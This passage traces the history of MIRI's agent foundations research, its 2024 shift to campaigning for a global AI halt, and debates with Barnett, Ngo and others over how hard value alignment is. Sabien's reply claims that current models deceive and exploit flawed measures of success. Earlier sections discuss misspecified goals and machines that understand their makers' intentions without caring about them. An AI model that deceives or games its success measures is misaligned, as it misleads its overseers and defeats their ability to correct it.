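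The other was infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, which is for learners whose hypotheses may not include the truth. In its simplest form, a hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open, so that many probability distributions fit it. The agent chooses the action that has the highest expected utility under the least favourable of them. For example, an agent might know only that the chance of rain is between 20 and 70 per cent. A picnic is worth 10 in dry weather and nothing in wet weather, so its expected value lies between 3 and 8. A museum visit is worth 5 in any weather. The agent goes to the museum, because 5 is more than the picnic's lowest expected value of 3.

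### From research to a campaign for a halt

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan and arguing with other researchers about how hard alignment was. According to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Yudkowsky wrote in late 2021 that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and he saw no way out through hard work alone. On 1 April 2022 he published a post announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". A colleague later said, with Yudkowsky's approval, that the title was an April Fool's joke but most of the post was serious. A staff member said around the same time that MIRI had no organisational plan for solving alignment and would fund any neglected idea that offered even a little hope.

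MIRI still thought the theoretical problems remained. It argued that people understood far less than they needed to, and that most alignment research avoided the main difficulties or assumed them away. In a passage quoted in the discussion of the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Soares wrote that his hope was undermined because nobody seemed to be working on the hard parts and he expected most people to recognise them too late. He said the difficulty alone would not have undermined it.

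In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. The main reasons he gave were that MIRI had less hope of anyone finding a technical solution in time, that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and that politicians and the public had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI had thought they would. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023, the median estimate of the time until general AI arrives was nine years and the mean was 14.6 years.

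Soares and Yudkowsky had a further reason. They thought that people should not try to align a superintelligence at their present level of intelligence, and that humanity should first find ways to make people smarter, perhaps by copying human minds into computers, and leave the problem to those smarter people. One colleague dissented in the same document, arguing that MIRI had most to offer through research and that its experience with agent foundations could help regulators.

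The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had become "increasingly pessimistic about this type of work yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes". MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different subject, or letting it become an independent group that raised its own money under MIRI's legal status, but decided that parting was best. MIRI's *September 2024 Newsletter* (2024) called the programme "recently discontinued". Demski, who lost his job, used the word "eliminated".

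MIRI's stated reason for ending the programme was lack of time. Open Philanthropy's advisers had doubted in 2016 that the work would help if advanced AI came soon. But the advisers had wanted more research on deep learning, while MIRI came to think that no technical programme was likely to finish before the danger arrived. If the problems had to be solved and there was too little time to solve them, the remaining option was to get more time. Before the team left, MIRI had already said that its objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide.

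MIRI has held to that position. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Late that year MIRI's technical governance team compared four ways governments might respond to AI and found that only a global halt avoided an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. The team then drafted a sample treaty to show that a halt was feasible. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced a daily service of AI news and commentary, and mentioned a newspaper article calling on the United States to lead a halt. In autumn 2026 MIRI said that a global conversation on AI had begun, and cited as background "a series of rogue AI incidents", a resignation from Anthropic and calls by AI executives for a possible slowdown. It used the incidents to support its campaign and did not present them as a reason to resume its theoretical research.

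Others have continued that research. Garrabrant and his colleagues left to work independently. Demski kept tiling agents as his main programme, as he set out in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), and this work led to the 2025 theorems on trust. Kosoy is developing a mathematical theory of agents that learn. John Wentworth studies abstraction, and hopes to show that very different minds will settle on the same concepts because of how the world is structured. Supporters of agent foundations also count Thornley's work on incomplete preferences and two theories of trained networks among its successors. Singular learning theory uses geometry to explain which solutions training finds, and computational mechanics describes what a good predictor must keep track of.

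Demski also thought MIRI's secrecy had slowed its work significantly, because private research lacks the feedback that public research gets. Some others at MIRI disagreed. There had always been an idea that something would happen if the researchers found something good enough, but it was never clear to him what.

### Did MIRI misjudge the difficulty of values?

In October 2023 Matthew Barnett, a researcher then at the forecasting group Epoch, argued on LessWrong that large language models had shown part of MIRI's case to be wrong. His argument went roughly as follows:

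1. Before a machine can pursue human values, its designers need some way of scoring outcomes about as well as a sensible person would.
2. MIRI treated the construction of such a score as a large part of the alignment problem.
3. GPT-4 comes close to providing one. It can read a description of an ordinary situation and judge fairly well whether people would approve, and anyone can question it about its answers.
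4. This part of the problem was therefore easier than MIRI had expected, and MIRI should think alignment somewhat less difficult as a result.

In a 2017 talk, Soares used the enchanted broom from Disney's *Fantasia* to illustrate the difficulty of specifying human preferences. The broom scores 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if not, so it floods the workshop. Its master's real preferences include penalties for flooding the room and for killing somebody, and many other terms he would never think to write down. GPT-4 can supply most of them on request. Barnett did not claim that this solved alignment, since designers still had to make a powerful system act on the score. He also did not accuse MIRI of predicting that machines would never understand people.

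Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had missed the point of MIRI's argument, which he said had always been about getting human values into a system's preferences rather than its predictions. He compared GPT-4's knowledge of values to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might need them, but the lack of them is not why nobody can build one. Rob Bensinger, also at MIRI, had drawn the same distinction in a 2013 LessWrong essay, *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*.

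The early texts support both sides. Yudkowsky wrote in his 2004 essay on coherent extrapolated volition that choosing something nice for the machine to do was easier than designing a framework for its goal that would not end in disaster. In its 2014 agenda, MIRI wrote that a system might understand its makers' intentions without caring about them, which is almost exactly the position MIRI took later. In 2015 Soares could not say how to make a machine pursue even a goal as simple as making diamond.

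Barnett's best evidence is *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* from 2007. The Outcome Pump in that essay has no mind, so the distinction between knowing what the user wants and caring about it does not apply, and the whole difficulty is in specifying the wish. If the user could have connected the pump to GPT-4's judgement, that judgement would have rated throwing his mother out of the building with an explosion as a bad way to save her. The smiley-face argument in *Magical Categories* was also about what a machine would learn from examples. In ordinary cases, training on an enormous amount of human writing has conveyed people's categories much better than that essay would lead one to expect. The 2014 agenda was also mixed, since two of its three technical problems about values were about labels that lose their meaning and examples that leave things out, rather than about caring.

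It was therefore too strong to say that MIRI had always meant preferences. Its early writers often did not separate the two difficulties they described. Bensinger's essay shows why they saw little need to. He argued that a machine clever enough to work out what its makers meant would already be too powerful to correct, so programmers would have to give it the right goal before it could understand them. GPT-4 had this understanding while its developers could still question, retrain and switch it off. Barnett was right that this is good news and that the old argument did not anticipate it.

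A language model that scores everyday situations well may fail on the strange outcomes that a powerful optimiser would look for. This is the extremal form of Goodhart's law described in *Embedded Agency*. The pump with GPT-4 attached might produce a future whose worst part was missing from the description given to the model, just as the original pump killed its user before he could reach the Regret Button. MIRI's argument was mostly about such outcomes, and Barnett's evidence covers only ordinary cases. Yudkowsky's distinction still matters because a model's answers to moral questions do not show what determines its actions.

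Critics have linked the dispute to MIRI's forecasting record. In the discussion of MIRI's 2024 communications strategy, one commenter said that Yudkowsky had expected a small group to write the code of a self-improving AI, had mocked approaches based on neural networks and had played down the importance of computing power. Those forecasts help to explain why specifying an AI's values once looked so hard, because programmers who write a mind by hand also have to write its values by hand, whereas a network can learn a great deal from human text. Clara Collier made a similar point in a review of the 2025 book for the magazine *Asterisk*, writing that modern systems differ completely from those Yudkowsky had imagined in 2008 and learn human ways of thinking from what people write, yet MIRI's conclusions had stayed the same.

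Duncan Sabien, who works for MIRI but was giving his own understanding, replied that the argument had never depended on how the machine was built. He said Yudkowsky had thought alignment would be difficult even if developers understood every part of a system, and that the problem is worse now that they grow systems they do not understand. He also said that current models show the kinds of failure MIRI predicted, including deception and the exploitation of flawed measures of success. His reply is consistent with the texts on self-modification and corrigibility, which assume little about how a machine is built. It is a weaker answer to Collier's point about values, because learning from human writing might change which goals a system is likely to acquire. MIRI needs a reason to think it does not, and the general claim that far more possible goals are bad than good does not show which goals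 a particular kind of training will produce.

### What MIRI's lack of success shows

If the institute that invented agent foundations gave it up, others may reasonably ask whether anyone should continue. One commenter argued that MIRI's judgement deserved weight because MIRI still had money for technical research and chose not to spend it that way. Another agreed that the work MIRI used to fund was unlikely to yield much, but did not extend this judgement to newer theories such as Wentworth's.

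A researcher whose work MIRI had supported thought that its withdrawal had done harm. In this account, when MIRI "essentially declared defeat", many people concluded that every approach of the kind was doomed. MIRI's extreme pessimism also discouraged them, since anyone who believed it had no reason to try. The researcher agreed that people understand agents poorly, but took this as a reason to be uncertain about everything, including how soon disaster would come. The researcher also thought that MIRI had made solid progress and could have made much more by drawing on learning theory, complexity theory and control theory instead of preferring its own inventions. If so, the slow pace was due more to MIRI's approach than to the subject.

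Garrabrant and Wentworth had already discussed how much could be inferred about the subject from the slow pace in an exchange in late 2021. Garrabrant divided MIRI's work into three eras, named after the people who led it: Yudkowsky from 2001 to 2013, Benya Fallenstein from 2014 to 2016, and himself from 2017. Nearly all the researchers changed from one era to the next, and the emphasis moved from agents that reason about themselves to agents embedded in the world, and then to abstraction. Yet he thought that all three groups had been studying agency in general, because anyone who thinks hard about the subject is drawn to the same questions. They used agents that search for proofs because they could prove things about them, and did not expect real AI to look like that. He believed that *Embedded Agency* had not mentioned AI at all before it was edited.

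Wentworth disagreed about the aim, saying that MIRI's researchers had a general theory in mind but had not worked on it directly for most of the institute's history. In his view, tiling agents and proof-based decision theory were test cases, and even logical induction mainly helped with problems of self-reference. He concluded that MIRI's slow progress was only weak evidence that the general theory was hard to find, and he gave his own plan a better than even chance of success. Garrabrant replied that Wentworth should give MIRI's record at least as much weight as he would if his own project had gone on for half as long. He added that this was modest evidence, since MIRI had averaged about four publicly visible researchers on agent foundations over the previous decade. That comes to about 40 researcher-years, or 20 at half weight.

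If the researchers were mainly curious about agency, as Garrabrant's account suggests, then MIRI's stated argument that aligned AI needed these theorems better explains why it funded the work than why researchers chose particular problems. Demski and Garrabrant had described their own motives in much the same way in 2018.

In August 2026 Richard Ngo, who had criticised "realism about rationality" eight years earlier, published two retrospectives on the alignment field that partly sided with MIRI. He argued that alignment researchers had set out to advance safety faster than the power of AI systems, and had done the opposite. The second retrospective, *What just happened?*, describes how. Christiano and others at OpenAI developed methods for training models on people's judgements, partly as a step towards safer systems. Their colleagues used these methods to make a language model follow instructions,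 and people preferred its answers to those of a model more than 100 times larger that had been trained without the methods. Another group, including researchers motivated by alignment, built a model that could search the web. According to Ngo, ChatGPT inherited much of that project's code, and its launch brought many billions of dollars into AI.

This history matters for judging agent foundations because Dewey had preferred learning from people as the alternative in 2017. Ngo called the approach that grew out of it "pragmatic alignment", and thought its followers had become too ready to justify any project by its expected consequences. MIRI had hardly used that standard. It had asked which problems would remain even if the task were much simpler, and Yudkowsky had warned readers in his rocket dialogue not to look for direct applications. But Ngo conceded that Christiano had been right on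 two large questions where Yudkowsky had expected otherwise. AI had improved much more gradually than Yudkowsky predicted, and developers had come close to general AI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence.

Ngo drew a different conclusion from the second fact than most people had. He thought both MIRI and Christiano had assumed that understanding intelligence was mainly useful for building an aligned machine from scratch. He wanted to use that understanding to align neural networks that other people had built without it. This would give agent foundations a purpose even though AI was developed without it, and it answers the charge that MIRI's theory was about the wrong kind of machine. But Dewey's objection applies again, because nobody has yet used the theory to explain or repair a real network.

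Several people who had taken part in the history answered him:

- Wei Dai objected that MIRI had made a strategic mistake as large as anyone's by planning to build a self-improving Friendly AI with a small team. Ngo replied that MIRI's plan would at least fail gracefully, because its first step was to understand agents.
- Jessica Taylor saw a tension in Ngo's view. If new concepts are so powerful, then agent foundations should also help people build more capable AI. Ngo acknowledged a deep gap in his argument and said that he had intuitions about why it would help safety more.
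- Vladimir Slepnev, who had first proved that two FairBots cooperate, said that the subject had little to do with aligning the AI systems now under development. He regarded it as an extremely enjoyable branch of mathematics and philosophy, and disliked seeing anyone oversell it.
- Another commenter suggested a simpler explanation for the field's failure, which was that making AI more capable is much easier than making it safe. If so, a different strategy might not have done much better.

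David Manheim remembered MIRI's aims differently from Wei Dai. He said its researchers had wanted to build reliable agents the way a pupil in a physics class might want to build rockets one day, knowing that they did not know enough to begin. By his account, they stopped because deconfusion was so slow, and everyone so wrong about the basics, that they did not expect to have reliable systems in time. Wei Dai based his view on MIRI's plan of about 2013, the absence of any clear retraction, and a later conversation in which Taylor told him that MIRI was recruiting for a serious attempt at general AI. MIRI's 2013 bylaws, which included building such a machine "as necessary", are compatible with either account.

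The question of whether there is a theory of intelligence to find also came up again. One reader doubted that something as complicated as intelligence could have a theory like those in physics, thought that one would rest on absurd simplifications, and preferred to study human minds. Ngo, who had once made nearly the same objection to MIRI, replied that few people could have imagined Newton's laws, natural selection or Turing machines before somebody found them, so a subject may look messy only because nobody understands it yet. He admitted that some fields have stayed messy.
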